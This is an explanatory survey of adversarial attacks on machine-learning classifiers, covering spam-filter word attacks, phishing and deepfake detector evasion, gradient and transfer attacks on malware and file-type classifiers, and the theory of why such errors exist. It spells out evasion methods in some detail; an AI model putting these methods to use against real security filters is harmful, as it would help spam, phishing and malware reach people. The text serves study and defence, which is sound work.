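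To find good words by testing, the spammer starts with a legitimate message that the filter accepts and turns it into spam, one word at a time, until the filter blocks it. The message is then just over the filter's threshold, so adding a good word will usually get it through. The spammer tries every word in a dictionary and keeps the ones that get the message through. To find the best of these, the spammer also adds a word that raises the message's spam score and checks which good words can outweigh it. The spammer only needs to know whether the filter accepts or blocks each message.

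Whether 60,000 test messages are worth sending depends on how many inboxes the filter protects. Lowd and Meek consider 100,000 reasonable if the spammer wants to get 10 million emails through, but think even 10,000 might be too many for a filter protecting only 1,000 accounts. Wittel and Wu think Graham-Cumming's method is impractical against one person but might be useful against a large group sharing a filter configuration.

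The maxent filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes in ordinary use, but an active attacker needed 9 words to beat it, compared with 29 for naive Bayes. Maxent gave some words much larger weights, so a few well-chosen words could change its score more. A defender who compared the filters only on ordinary spam would therefore have picked the one easier to attack.

Lowd and Meek found that when spammers added words from a list of 1,000 good words, naive Bayes filters blocked 63% to 87% less spam and maxent filters blocked over 99% less. After they retrained the filters on 5,000 messages that included spam modified in this way, the same attacks had almost no effect. But the spammer in this test kept using the old list. A real spammer could search again for words that worked against the retrained filter, so the result mainly shows that a defender can stop an attack from being reused.

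Many accounts of these experiments, including Graham-Cumming's own, call the attacks "Bayesian poisoning". Poisoning now usually means tampering with a model's training data, but most of these attacks are evasion. Graham-Cumming's 2006 article describes one attack that works through training. He sent a filter 341,700 spam messages that each contained one made-up word, which diluted the weights of real spam words, and 101 of 3,417 ordinary spam messages then got through. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues later showed that an attacker who controls 1% of the training messages can make SpamBayes useless. Stopping spammers from testing the filter would not prevent attacks on its training.

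### How repeated tries add up

A selection attack, which leaves the inputs unaltered, becomes more likely to succeed with each new input the attacker tries. Suppose the classifier misses a share p of such inputs and its errors are independent. The chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With a miss rate of 1% and 100 tries, this is about 63%.

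| Miss rate | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries | 10,000 tries | Tries for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 693 |
| 0.04% | 0.4% | 4% | 33% | 98% | 1,733 |

If a defender cuts the miss rate by a factor of ten, the attacker needs about ten times as many tries to get through, which helps only if extra tries burden the attacker. At the lowest miss rate in the table, which Graham-Cumming measured for random words, about 4 of 10,000 messages would arrive. That is far too few for an advertising campaign, but the spammer could learn from the messages that arrive.

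Tries are often not independent. Sending the same file to a deterministic classifier 100 times amounts to one try, and 100 slight variations may not be much better, because they probably share whatever got the original caught. Attackers also differ in what they have to send. Suppose a filter catches every message from half of all spammers because of what they sell, and misses 2% of messages from the other half. The average miss rate is 1%, for which the formula 1 − (1 − p)^n gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, but the actual average chance is only 43%. More generally, when miss rates vary between attackers, putting the average into the formula overestimates how many attackers will succeed, because (1 − p)^n is convex in p.

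The defender can make later tries less likely to succeed by suspending suspicious accounts or retraining the filter, while the attacker can improve the odds by using each result to choose the next try. Lowd and Meek point out that a spammer who sends random variations learns very little if the filter blocks all of them. Their method avoids this by starting from a message near the threshold, where a single word can change the result.

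A fixed, deterministic classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, so an attacker who has found one input it misclassifies can reuse that input and succeed every time. Ian Goodfellow discussed this problem in a 2019 paper on dynamic models and correlated attacks.

Suppose a spammer wants to send 10 million emails through a filter with a miss rate of 1%. If each email makes a different offer, about 100,000 will arrive. If the spammer tests 100 offers first, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The spammer can then send 10 million copies of that one, and all of them will arrive. In both cases, the filter's miss rate on the original pool of offers is 1%.

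This works only while the filter stays the same and all the recipients share it. Wittel and Wu say that a spammer can keep reusing a message if the filter hasn't been retrained on it, or if retraining doesn't help the filter catch the next version. Sending millions of copies makes it more likely that somebody will report one. If each recipient has a personal filter, getting a message past one filter may be only weak evidence that it will get past the next.

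### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

These experiments show what an attacker could do, but not how often attackers do it. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, looked for evidence from industry. A gradient shows how a small change in each part of the input would affect a model's score. Attackers who have the model can calculate its gradients and make the changes that lower the score fastest, as many attacks in research papers do.

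Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. In August 2022 it had more than 1,600 reports, but only 2 matched "evasion" and only 6 matched "adversarial machine learning". This is weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because an attack gets into the database only if somebody notices and reports it.

They then examined the logs of a security company's phishing detector, which uses several image classifiers to check logos, login forms and similar features. The detector scores each page and sends those with inconclusive scores to human analysts. As Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues explain in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (2023), companies have begun using machine learning to find pages that look like those of well-known brands because fixed blocklists can't keep up with phishing.

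In July 2022 the detector analysed hundreds of thousands of pages related to the 40 domains that phishers imitated most, and was uncertain about 9,174 of them. Two of the researchers searched screenshots of these pages for possible adversarial examples and stopped when they had found 100. By then they had looked at about 4,600 pages, so only about 2% of those looked like attempts at evasion. Almost all the others were due to ordinary distribution shift: they differed from the training data because, for instance, a company had a new logo or a page's background kept changing.

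The 100 pages used simple tricks, often more than one at a time. The most common were changing the style of the company's name (25 pages), blurring the logo (23) and cropping (20). Sixteen pages left out the company's name, 13 had no logo, and 12 had a different logo. Others stretched the logo, put patterns behind it or misspelled words such as "password". Many of these tricks stop software from reading the text in an image, and phishers have used them for decades.

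Some of these pages may not be active attacks. A phisher who blurs a logo because blurring has worked elsewhere is making a blind change, and one who leaves the logo out may be careless. A screenshot can't show whether a phisher tested pages against this detector. Testing would be slow, because the phisher would have to subscribe to the company's product, open the phishing page and wait to see whether the company added it to a blocklist.

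The study could also have missed the most successful attacks. It included only pages the detector was uncertain about, so it would have excluded any page the detector confidently accepted. Attackers who can calculate gradients might well aim for such confident acceptance. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, so they could have overlooked changes too small to see.

Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they can't be certain how anyone made the pages, and that only asking the attacker would settle it. They still think the attackers are unlikely to have used gradients, because the simple tricks worked and took much less effort. Their poster about the study says that real attackers may compute gradients, but that they can't yet prove it.

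### Why guessing is often enough

A research seminar in July 2022 partly inspired the study. Apruzzese and colleagues recall that several people from industry remarked there that "real attackers guess". Surveys suggest that many companies weren't very worried about more sophisticated attacks. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies by Kumar and others, most participants didn't know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning, and their main worry was poisoning. When Grosse and others asked hundreds of practitioners in 2022 about defending against such attacks, the general response was "Why do so?" These surveys covered defenders' concerns, which may not match what attackers were doing.

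Attackers guess partly because they often can't see the model or its output. Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook fights spam with several layers of defence. The first looks for automated activity, which stops attackers from sending many test posts in a short time. The next checks whether an account is fake or stolen, and another looks for unusual behaviour, such as acting much faster than normal users. A classifier examines the content of the post only after these checks. A blocked spammer usually can't tell which layer was responsible, and may get different responses to the same post. Gradients of the content classifier would not help a spammer get past the other layers.

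Cost is another reason. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, argued in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious pattern that defenders could recognize, not the optimization behind an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when its detectors already miss many attacks that are more common.

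In a 2021 competition, contestants evaded phishing detectors without gradients. They had to modify ten phishing pages so that each looked the same but evaded seven detectors. They could submit any page and see the probability of phishing that each detector assigned to it. Four teams succeeded with every page and every detector, using 320, 343, 608 and 9,982 queries.

The winning team had planned to build its own copies of the detectors and attack those, but gave this up because it would have taken too many queries. Its two members instead relied on their knowledge of web pages. They made their last submission after 42 days, whereas the single person in third place needed only 12. The winners were waiting to see how others did, so they probably didn't work for all 42 days. The team in fourth place seems to have automated its search, and so used many more queries but probably less human effort.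 Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries alone is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes.

All these contestants were active attackers, and they got much better feedback than the phishers in the company's logs. A team could see that a change had lowered a probability from 0.8 to 0.6 and build on it. A real phisher usually learns only whether the page was blocked, often after a delay.

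### The dispute over gradient attacks

The argument also appears in research on network intrusion detection, such as *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems, Especially Dynamic Ones* (2023). Dynamic systems are those whose models keep changing. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that real attackers don't have access to the model's gradients, that outsiders usually can't query the system, and that the features of network traffic depend on one another, so an attacker can't change each one freely. It considers blind changes the most practical attack because they require no knowledge of the model and are very easy to make.

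These are good reasons to expect gradient attacks to be rare, but neither paper adds much evidence about what attackers do. Both cite Apruzzese and colleagues' observation that nobody has found a real attacker who uses gradients. A 2026 claim that there is still no evidence of such attackers therefore rests largely on a study from 2022.

Known cases of attacks on real systems show that such attacks are possible, but they can't be used to estimate how common they are. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real attacks, mostly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the research organization MITRE. Some were demonstrations by academics with no malicious purpose, and it is unclear who would carry them out in earnest. Others would not have achieved what a real attacker would want.

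Researchers who take gradient attacks more seriously can reply that we should expect little evidence of them even if they happen. A log contains the input and the classifier's response, but usually not how the attacker made the input. An attacker could calculate gradients offline on a surrogate model and submit only the finished file. The defender would then see one ordinary-looking submission, without earlier attempts that might reveal the attack.

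*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack on a file-type classifier and suggests that an attacker without gradients could instead try random changes and keep the best one at each step. Gradients make this search more efficient by showing which parts of the file matter most. The paper assumes that attackers with and without gradients would otherwise use a similar strategy. If so, hiding the gradients wouldn't give much protection against an attacker who can send enough test files.

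Malware developers who test their code against public scanning services already search in a similar way. They don't need gradients, but their files still depend on the scanners' results, so attackers who don't calculate gradients aren't necessarily passive.

Cost may also become less of an obstacle. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, points out that optimization methods can produce adversarial examples automatically and on a large scale. Gradients can help even if the detector uses hand-designed features, as long as the attacker can turn the desired changes in those features into a working program. Berlin objects that a tool for doing this is expensive to build, but attackers would have to build it only once, and if somebody sold or published it, many others could use it cheaply.

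Simple tricks are also attractive only as long as they work. Wittel and Wu wrote in 2004 that spammers would adopt a new method only if they expected the gain to outweigh the effort. The phishers in the 2022 study could confuse a commercial detector by blurring a logo, so they had little reason to try anything harder. If the company trained its detector to recognize blurred logos, some phishers would probably switch to another simple trick. Gradient attacks would become more attractive if defenders blocked most simple tricks, and we can't infer from the 2022 phishing pages how attackers would behave then.

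## How crafted adversarial examples are made

The phishers who blurred logos were probably guessing what would confuse a detector. An attacker with more information can calculate which changes will help. Researchers treat this as an optimization problem, and most published attacks approximate its solution.

### The optimization problem

The attacker starts with an input that the classifier handles correctly and looks for the permitted change that makes the classifier most wrong. In the notation of *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, the attacker chooses δ to:

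maximize L(x + δ, y; θ), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

- x is the starting input, written as a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image.
- δ is the change, a list of the same length that the attacker adds to x.
- y is the correct label, which here is "malicious".
- θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the word weights in a spam filter.
- L is the loss, a number that is low when the model gives the correct label and high when it is confidently wrong.
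- ‖δ‖ is the size of the change, and ε is the upper limit on it. The size may be the number of features that change, the ordinary length of δ, or the largest change to any one feature.

After training has adjusted the model's parameters θ to make the loss small on known inputs, the attacker leaves θ unchanged and adjusts the input to make the loss large. For a classifier with only two labels, this means lowering the input's malicious score.

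The problem is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note, so no known method solves every case quickly. Attackers approximate the solution with gradients, here of the loss rather than the score. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a single step:

δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" keeps only the plus or minus for each feature. Every feature moves by the full ε, up if that raises the loss and down otherwise. If the limit applies to the largest change in any one feature, this is the best possible attack on a two-class linear classifier. In a neural network the gradient changes as the input moves, so later attacks usually take many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient each time and trimming the total change whenever it exceeds the limit. A successful change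 may still exist even if this search doesn't find one.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried the single step on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range, though people could still read the digits.

### Why many small changes add up

In the earlier example of a filter with two normal curves, benign scores had a mean of 0 and malicious scores a mean of 2. Suppose the score is now the sum of 100 independent features, each multiplied by a weight of 0.1. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, and a mean of 0 for benign inputs and 0.2 for malicious ones, the scores follow the same two curves.

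An attacker who knows the weights lowers every feature by 0.1, a tenth of its standard deviation. Each change lowers the score by only 0.01, but together they lower it by 1. The mean malicious score is now 1, while the threshold for a 1% FPR is still 2.33, so the TPR falls from about 37% to about 9%.

If the attacker instead moves each feature up or down by 0.1 at random, most of the effects on the score cancel out. The score typically changes by 0.01 × √100 = 0.1 and is as likely to rise as to fall, so the TPR stays at about 37%. The crafted and random changes are the same size by all three measures and differ only in direction.

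The difference between moving features in the right direction and in random directions grows with the number of features. With 10,000 features, each weighted 0.01 so that the curves stay the same, moving every feature by 0.1 in the right direction lowers the score by 10, while random directions still move it by only about 0.1. Goodfellow and colleagues used a similar argument to explain why image classifiers, which have many input features, are so easy to fool. They thought neural networks behave enough like linear models for this to happen to them too. As support, they found that a network trained on digits with random noise still misclassified 86% to 90% of crafted digits.

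Real attackers often can't change every feature. For example, a mortgage offer has to mention a mortgage. If the attacker in the 100-feature example could lower only 25 features, the score would fall by 0.25 and the TPR would fall only to about 28%.

### What the attacker may send

A limit on ‖δ‖ simplifies calculation, but the inputs an attacker can send depend on the purpose of the attack. Gilmer and colleagues describe five action spaces, or ranges of inputs available to an attacker.

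| Action space | What the attacker may send | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | A given input, with changes that no human could notice | Gilmer and colleagues found no convincing real case |
| Content-preserving perturbation | A given input, with any changes that keep its content | Someone illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and crops the picture to avoid copyright detection |
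| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a human would take for a normal input | An innocent-sounding advertisement gives a command to a voice assistant |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that carries the attacker's content or payload | Spam that still advertises, or malware that still works |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

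Research on defences has concentrated on the first of these, or on a mathematical stand-in for it. Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty papers in which the attacker receives a random input and may change it only slightly. These papers often give the example of a stop sign altered slightly to confuse a self-driving car, though someone who wanted to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Similarly, someone streaming a stolen boxing match can crop the picture obviously, because the viewers are on the attacker's side and will put up with it.

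The size of a numerical change is also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting an image by one pixel is hard to see but changes many pixel values a lot. Gilmer and colleagues tested a digit classifier that was the best available at resisting small changes. They drew a line across each digit in a random position, which left the digit readable, and typically found an error within six queries.

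Malware and spam fit the small-change rules badly. A spam message written from scratch has no starting input x. Malware authors already encrypt their programs and randomize the code that decrypts them, which can change most of the file. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* points out that a file with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to an attacker as one with 10, provided it still does its harm. The paper still counts changed bytes to measure how sensitive a classifier is and to help compare defences.

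The small-change rules also permit changes that an attacker can't use, since changing a single byte may stop a program from working. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* therefore replaces x + δ with h(x; δ), where h is an operation that keeps the input usable, such as adding a new section to a program file. The numbers in δ control what the operation adds and how much. The attacker still maximizes the loss, but only over files that should work.

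### What the attacker knows

In a white-box setting, the attacker has full access to the model and can calculate its gradients directly. In a black-box setting, the attacker lacks this access but can learn from the classifier's outputs on queries or work against a substitute model.

An attacker can get much the same information from queries as from gradients. If the filter in the 100-feature example reports its score, an attacker can learn every weight with 101 queries, one for the original input and one after changing each feature. This would take far too long for an image with 150,000 values. Attackers can instead estimate the gradient by adding random patterns to the image and averaging the patterns, each weighted by the change it causes in the score.

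Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Deepfakes*, attacked detectors of fake videos with full access and with query access. With full access, they fooled the detectors 99.05% of the time on uncompressed video, but ordinary video compression could undo the changes. To make the changes more likely to survive compression, they then searched for ones that worked on average across blurred, shifted and resized copies. With query access, they estimated gradients from the probabilities the detector returned.

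The number of queries also depends on what the attacker tries. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* describes an attack that added material from benign programs to malware. The attack needed 10 to 500 queries, compared with tens of thousands for other methods, but made the files about 700 kilobytes larger on average.

In a transfer attack, the attacker crafts an input against a surrogate model and sends it to the real target. This can work because, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, models with different designs and training data often misclassify the same adversarial examples. Suppose the surrogate for the 100-feature filter has the right sign for 80 of the weights. The 20 wrong changes cancel 20 of the right ones, so the score falls by 0.6 instead of 1, and the TPR falls to about 18%. If only half the signs are right, the attack works no better than random changes.

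Attackers can improve their chances by fooling several surrogates at once, since a change that works on all of them is less likely to exploit a quirk of one. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) did this with seven detectors of AI-generated images, producing 216,000 altered images from 24,000 originals. The altered images lowered the performance of every other detector the researchers tested, and some also got past commercial detectors. The researchers saved the images without lossy compression; such compression might have weakened the attack.

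Newer detectors have the same problem. Some pass an image through part of an image generator and measure how well the output matches the original. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) found that attacks made against one such detector also worked on others that used a different generator. *Fragile Reconstruction* (2026) found that such detectors remained highly vulnerable when the attacker knew neither their training data nor their method.

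Transfer often succeeds only partly. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* altered a sample of the Petya ransomware to fool a research model and then submitted it to VirusTotal, where the number of products that detected it fell from 59 to 40. That would help an attacker whose victims used one of the other 19, but most of the products still detected the file.

### Programs that still have to run

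Unlike a photograph, a program may crash when it is altered. *REPLICANT* (2026) distinguishes attacks in feature space, which change the list of numbers that the classifier receives, from attacks in problem space, which change the program itself. A feature-space attack might show that a detector would accept a program if it made no network connections, but an attacker can't use that result if the program steals passwords and has to send them somewhere.

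*Phantomware* (2026) concludes that evading a detector may be impossible for a given malicious program. Only certain variants keep the program's function, and if the detector flags all of them, no search can find one that evades it. This follows directly from the definitions, so it doesn't show how often real detectors flag every working variant. The result also applies to one program at a time, and the attacker may be able to write another that does the same harm.

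Researchers will overestimate how well an attack succeeds if they don't check that their altered programs still work, because a detector that accepts broken malware may not have made a harmful mistake. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026) examined earlier attacks on Android malware detectors. Previous studies had often checked, at most, that an altered app would install and start. Scano and colleagues ran the original and altered apps on a phone and compared which system functions they called.

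Scano and colleagues, who were presenting a rival attack, tested 50 apps released by the developers of an earlier one. Only 20 ran without errors, and only 8 still made the same calls as the originals. With the original code of another attack, they could build only 4 altered apps out of 100, and none of those ran properly. Requiring the same calls is a strict test, since an app could skip some and still do harm, but many of the apps crashed.

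### A synthetic-image detector before and after attack

In 2020, one of the best detectors of synthetic images was a neural network by Wang and others. They had trained it on images from a single generator, ProGAN, but it also worked well on images from ten others. Blurring and JPEG compression hardly affected it, and its AUROC stayed above 0.94. Carlini and Farid (2020) tested it against changes designed to fool it in *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks*.

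| Change to the fake images | Access to the detector | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The smallest possible change to the pixels | Full | 0.97 | 0.0005 |
| The same visible patch on every image, covering 1% of it | Full | 0.97 | 0.085 |
| One fixed adjustment to the generator's settings | Full | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Small pixel changes transferred from a surrogate | None | 0.96 | 0.22 |

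Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. The much lower values mean the detector usually rated altered fakes as more likely to be real than genuine photographs. Reversing its answers wouldn't help, because it would then accept unaltered fakes.

With full access to the detector, Carlini and Farid got half the fakes accepted as real by making the smallest possible change to 1% of their pixels, and about 90% accepted by changing 4%. Fooling an ordinary object classifier with the same design took changes at least ten times larger. The average change that fooled the detector lined up with the 8 × 8 blocks used in JPEG compression. Carlini and Farid suspected that the detector had learned a compression pattern in its training images, but they hadn't confirmed this.

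For the attack without access to the detector by Wang and others, Carlini and Farid trained a smaller one, which made about three times as many errors. Attacks on this substitute still brought the real detector below random guessing. However, Carlini and Farid had trained the substitute on images from ProGAN, the same generator that Wang and others had used. An attacker who didn't know the source of the training images might have done worse.

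Carlini and Farid doubted that real attackers would limit themselves to invisible changes. Someone who needs a profile picture for a fake account could instead use a selection attack, uploading different fakes until the detector misses one. If the detector catches 90% of fakes, this takes ten uploads on average.

They also thought the advantage would shift over time. A forger who adapts to a detector has the advantage for hours or days, which may be long enough for a post on social media. Over months or years, defenders can learn the forger's methods and find the old fakes.

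Ordinary distribution shift later degraded this detector's performance to a similar degree, as it did for the others described earlier. Eddoubi and colleagues tested the detector on unaltered images from four newer generators and measured an AUROC of 0.46 for the published version and 0.99 after retraining.

### An attack on Gmail's malware detection

*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* examined Magika, a classifier that helped Gmail identify the file types of attachments. Gmail first checked attachments for signs of known malware, then used the file type to choose a suitable scanner, such as one for PDFs. If Magika mistook a malicious PDF for another type of file, the PDF could go to a scanner that wasn't designed to find what was wrong with it, and the attacker wouldn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

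Google had published Magika, and Gmail used a version with the same parameters, so anyone could attack Gmail's version with full access to the model. The researchers took ten files of each of the 113 types Magika recognized and measured how often they could make it misidentify a file by changing a few bytes.

| Attacker's position | Bytes changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, ignoring whether the file still works | 5 | 90% |
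| Full access, keeping the file valid | 13 | 90% |
| One surrogate from a separate training run | 10 | 35% |
| Many surrogates, against Google's new defence | 50 | 20% |

The second row covers only seven common file types, so the two rows aren't exactly comparable. Still, keeping the files valid made the attack only slightly harder, because most formats have space for comments or other data that programs ignore. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, so a few changed bytes make up a larger share of its input than of the whole file.

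These success rates are for getting a file misidentified, which doesn't guarantee that Gmail will deliver it. With Google's permission, the researchers also sent a malicious PDF to their own Gmail account, and it arrived. But they had chosen a file that popular antivirus products already missed, and they had to evade Gmail's other file checks as well as Magika. The PDF arrived without its usual file extension, so some recipients' computers might not have opened it. This demonstration was the only part of the study in which the researchers confirmed that altered files were still malicious.

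They then looked for a defence that would let Google keep publishing Magika while Gmail used a private version. Retraining the private version reduced the success rate of attacks built with a single surrogate to the 35% in the table. But attackers could train more surrogates and fool them all, which brought the success rate close to that of attacks with full access. Changing the model's design, or which parts of the file it read, made attacks harder but had the same weakness.

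The defence that Google adopted scrambles the bytes with a secret key before the private model reads them. It uses one round of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a common cipher that normally applies at least ten. The model learns to classify the scrambled bytes, so a surrogate with a different key learns to respond to different patterns. In the 100-feature example, the surrogate's signs would become little better than guesses. Even an attacker with 512 surrogates did badly. One round had little effect on the model's accuracy on ordinary files and added less than a microsecond of processing time per file, but more rounds would have greatly reduced that accuracy.

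Transfer may not explain all of the attacks that still succeeded. The defended model also made mistakes when the researchers changed many bytes at random, so an attacker making random changes could sometimes fool it too. The defence removes most of the advantage an attacker gets from the published model, but it does not rule out every way of crafting an attack. For example, someone who obtained the private model and its key could still calculate gradients.

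## Whether ordinary errors and crafted errors have the same cause

Google's scrambled version of Magika still misidentified some files after researchers changed their bytes at random. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) argues that random errors like these and crafted errors belong to the same set, and that an attacker finds the ones nearest to a given input. If so, a defender who reduces one kind should also reduce the other. A rival hypothesis is that the patterns that make a classifier accurate on ordinary inputs often also make it easy to attack.

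### How a random error implies a crafted one

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly and its boundary near that image is flat, at a distance d. Now add Gaussian noise, which changes each value in the image by an independent, normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part also has a standard deviation of σ, however many values the image contains. The share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong, μ, is the chance that this part exceeds d:

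μ = Φ(−d/σ), so d = −σΦ⁻¹(μ)

Here Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

In an example from Ford and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation σ of 0.1 and the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so the nearest error is 2.33σ, or 0.23, away. The noise has a typical length of σ√n, where n is the number of values in the input. For a small colour photograph with 3,072 values, that is about 5.5, so an attacker needs a change about a twenty-fourth as long as the noise. With three values, the noise would be 0.17 long, shorter than the distance to the nearest error. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) had already found that linear classifiers withstand random noise better than crafted changes by a factor proportional to √n.

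The formula also shows how slowly the nearest error recedes as random errors become rarer:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to the nearest error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in a billion | 0.60 |

A defender who cut the error rate from 1% to one in a million would only double the distance an attacker has to cover.

The argument assumes a flat boundary and Gaussian noise that leaves the correct label unchanged. It also concerns errors on noisy copies, not on the original inputs, so it applies more to blind changes and careless image processing than to passive attacks in general. Word counts and program files don't have Gaussian noise, so for spam and malware the formula is only an analogy.

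### How well trained networks fit the formula

Ford and colleagues tested networks on two collections of photographs: CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small images, and ImageNet, which has a thousand classes of larger ones. They trained some networks normally and others on noisy images. For CIFAR-10 they also used a network made with adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly alters inputs to fool the current model and trains it to label the altered inputs correctly.

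For each test image, one study found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used a gradient attack to look for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated most, with errors farther away than predicted.

An ImageNet network mistook 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph for a miniature poodle. From that rate, the formula predicted that the nearest poodle error was at a distance of 0.246 from the photograph, and an attack found one fairly close to that, at 0.189. But when the attack could aim for any wrong label, it found an error at 0.024. The rate of one kind of random error may therefore be a poor guide to the distance of the nearest error of any kind.

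For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that if a classifier gets a share μ of noisy copies wrong, at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. A flat boundary puts errors as far away as this limit allows. All five networks that Ford and colleagues measured were already close to the limit, so they could not have become much harder to attack around noisy images without making fewer random errors. The inequality doesn't limit the distance from the clean image to the nearest error, though. One network trained adversarially on handwritten digits resisted small crafted changes better without improving in noise, because its boundary was not close to flat.

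Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, crafted errors and then measured how often random changes to the same images also caused errors. They trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. For a typical pair, a gradient attack succeeded on 90% of the test images. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images. At least one random change caused an error on 0.17% of the images when the changes were up to twice the size of the crafted one, on 2.6% at up to five times the size, and on 41% at up to ten times.

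The bound that Sutton and colleagues prove for a flat boundary would allow success on only about 2 images in 10,000 at ten times the length. Either the real boundaries are curved or the attack missed some closer errors. Even so, a developer who tried a few thousand modest random changes on each image would have concluded that these networks were stable.

Researchers disagree about how much training on noise helps against crafted changes. Ford and colleagues found a moderate benefit. Sutton and colleagues found no significant benefit, even with large noise, and also found a large loss of accuracy. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which random changes during training made a model more reliable in noise but left it with almost no resistance to the worst-case change. These results could be consistent if, as the table above suggests, noise training moves the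 nearest error only slightly farther away. A benefit would then appear only in tests that permit very small changes.

*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven image datasets. In most cases, adversarial training improved resistance to random changes to images more than methods designed for that purpose did. Those methods also protected less against crafted changes, but they kept more accuracy on clean images.

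### Features that predict well but change easily

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute crafted errors to patterns the model has learned from its data. These patterns do predict the correct label, but a small change to the input can reverse them. The word "Tuesday" in the mortgage offer is a simple example. In photographs, such patterns may mean nothing to a person.

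Their main evidence is an experiment that Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated on CIFAR-10 in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*. They took each training photograph, picked a label at random, and crafted a small change that made a network give that label. They then relabelled the photograph to match, so a picture that still looked like a dog might carry the label "ship". A new network trained only on these pictures got 62.0% of ordinary, correctly labelled photographs right, compared with 10% for guessing.

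In a harder version, Crawford and colleagues labelled every picture as the next class in the list, so a network that relied on the visible content would consistently give the wrong answer. The new network still scored 33.4%. It could only have learned the right answers from the crafted changes, so those changes must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs. This helps explain why attacks transfer between models, since separately trained models often learn the same useful patterns.

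Some crafted errors don't depend on such patterns. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting points. They treated an error as a bug in one network if the change that caused it barely affected the other four. When an attacker could change each colour value by up to 3 of its 255 levels, about 40% of successful attacks moved the other networks' answers less than a tenth as far as a real change of class would. When the limit was 8 levels, 0.2% did. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the relabelling experiment with changes designed not to affect other networks, the new network scored 11.3%, barely better than guessing.

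The two accounts are compatible. Ford and colleagues describe how far away the errors are, while Ilyas and colleagues explain why the boundary lies where it does. Both fit the earlier filter with 100 features, whose boundary is flat and whose features are each slightly predictive and easy to change. But they suggest different remedies. Making random errors rarer moves crafted errors farther away, while making the model ignore fragile features removes information it used to classify ordinary inputs.

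### Whether robustness has to cost accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that this loss of accuracy is unavoidable in a simple setting. *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives a version of that setting with one strong feature, which matches the label 90% of the time, and n weak ones. Each weak feature has a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 10/√n in the direction of the correct label.

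With 10,000 weak features, each mean is 0.1. The average of these features has a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is almost never wrong. But an attacker who moves every weak feature by 0.2 in the wrong direction reverses the sign of the average, which makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is immune to this attack, but it gets 10% of ordinary inputs wrong. More data would not help, because this distribution has no feature that is both highly reliable and hard to change.

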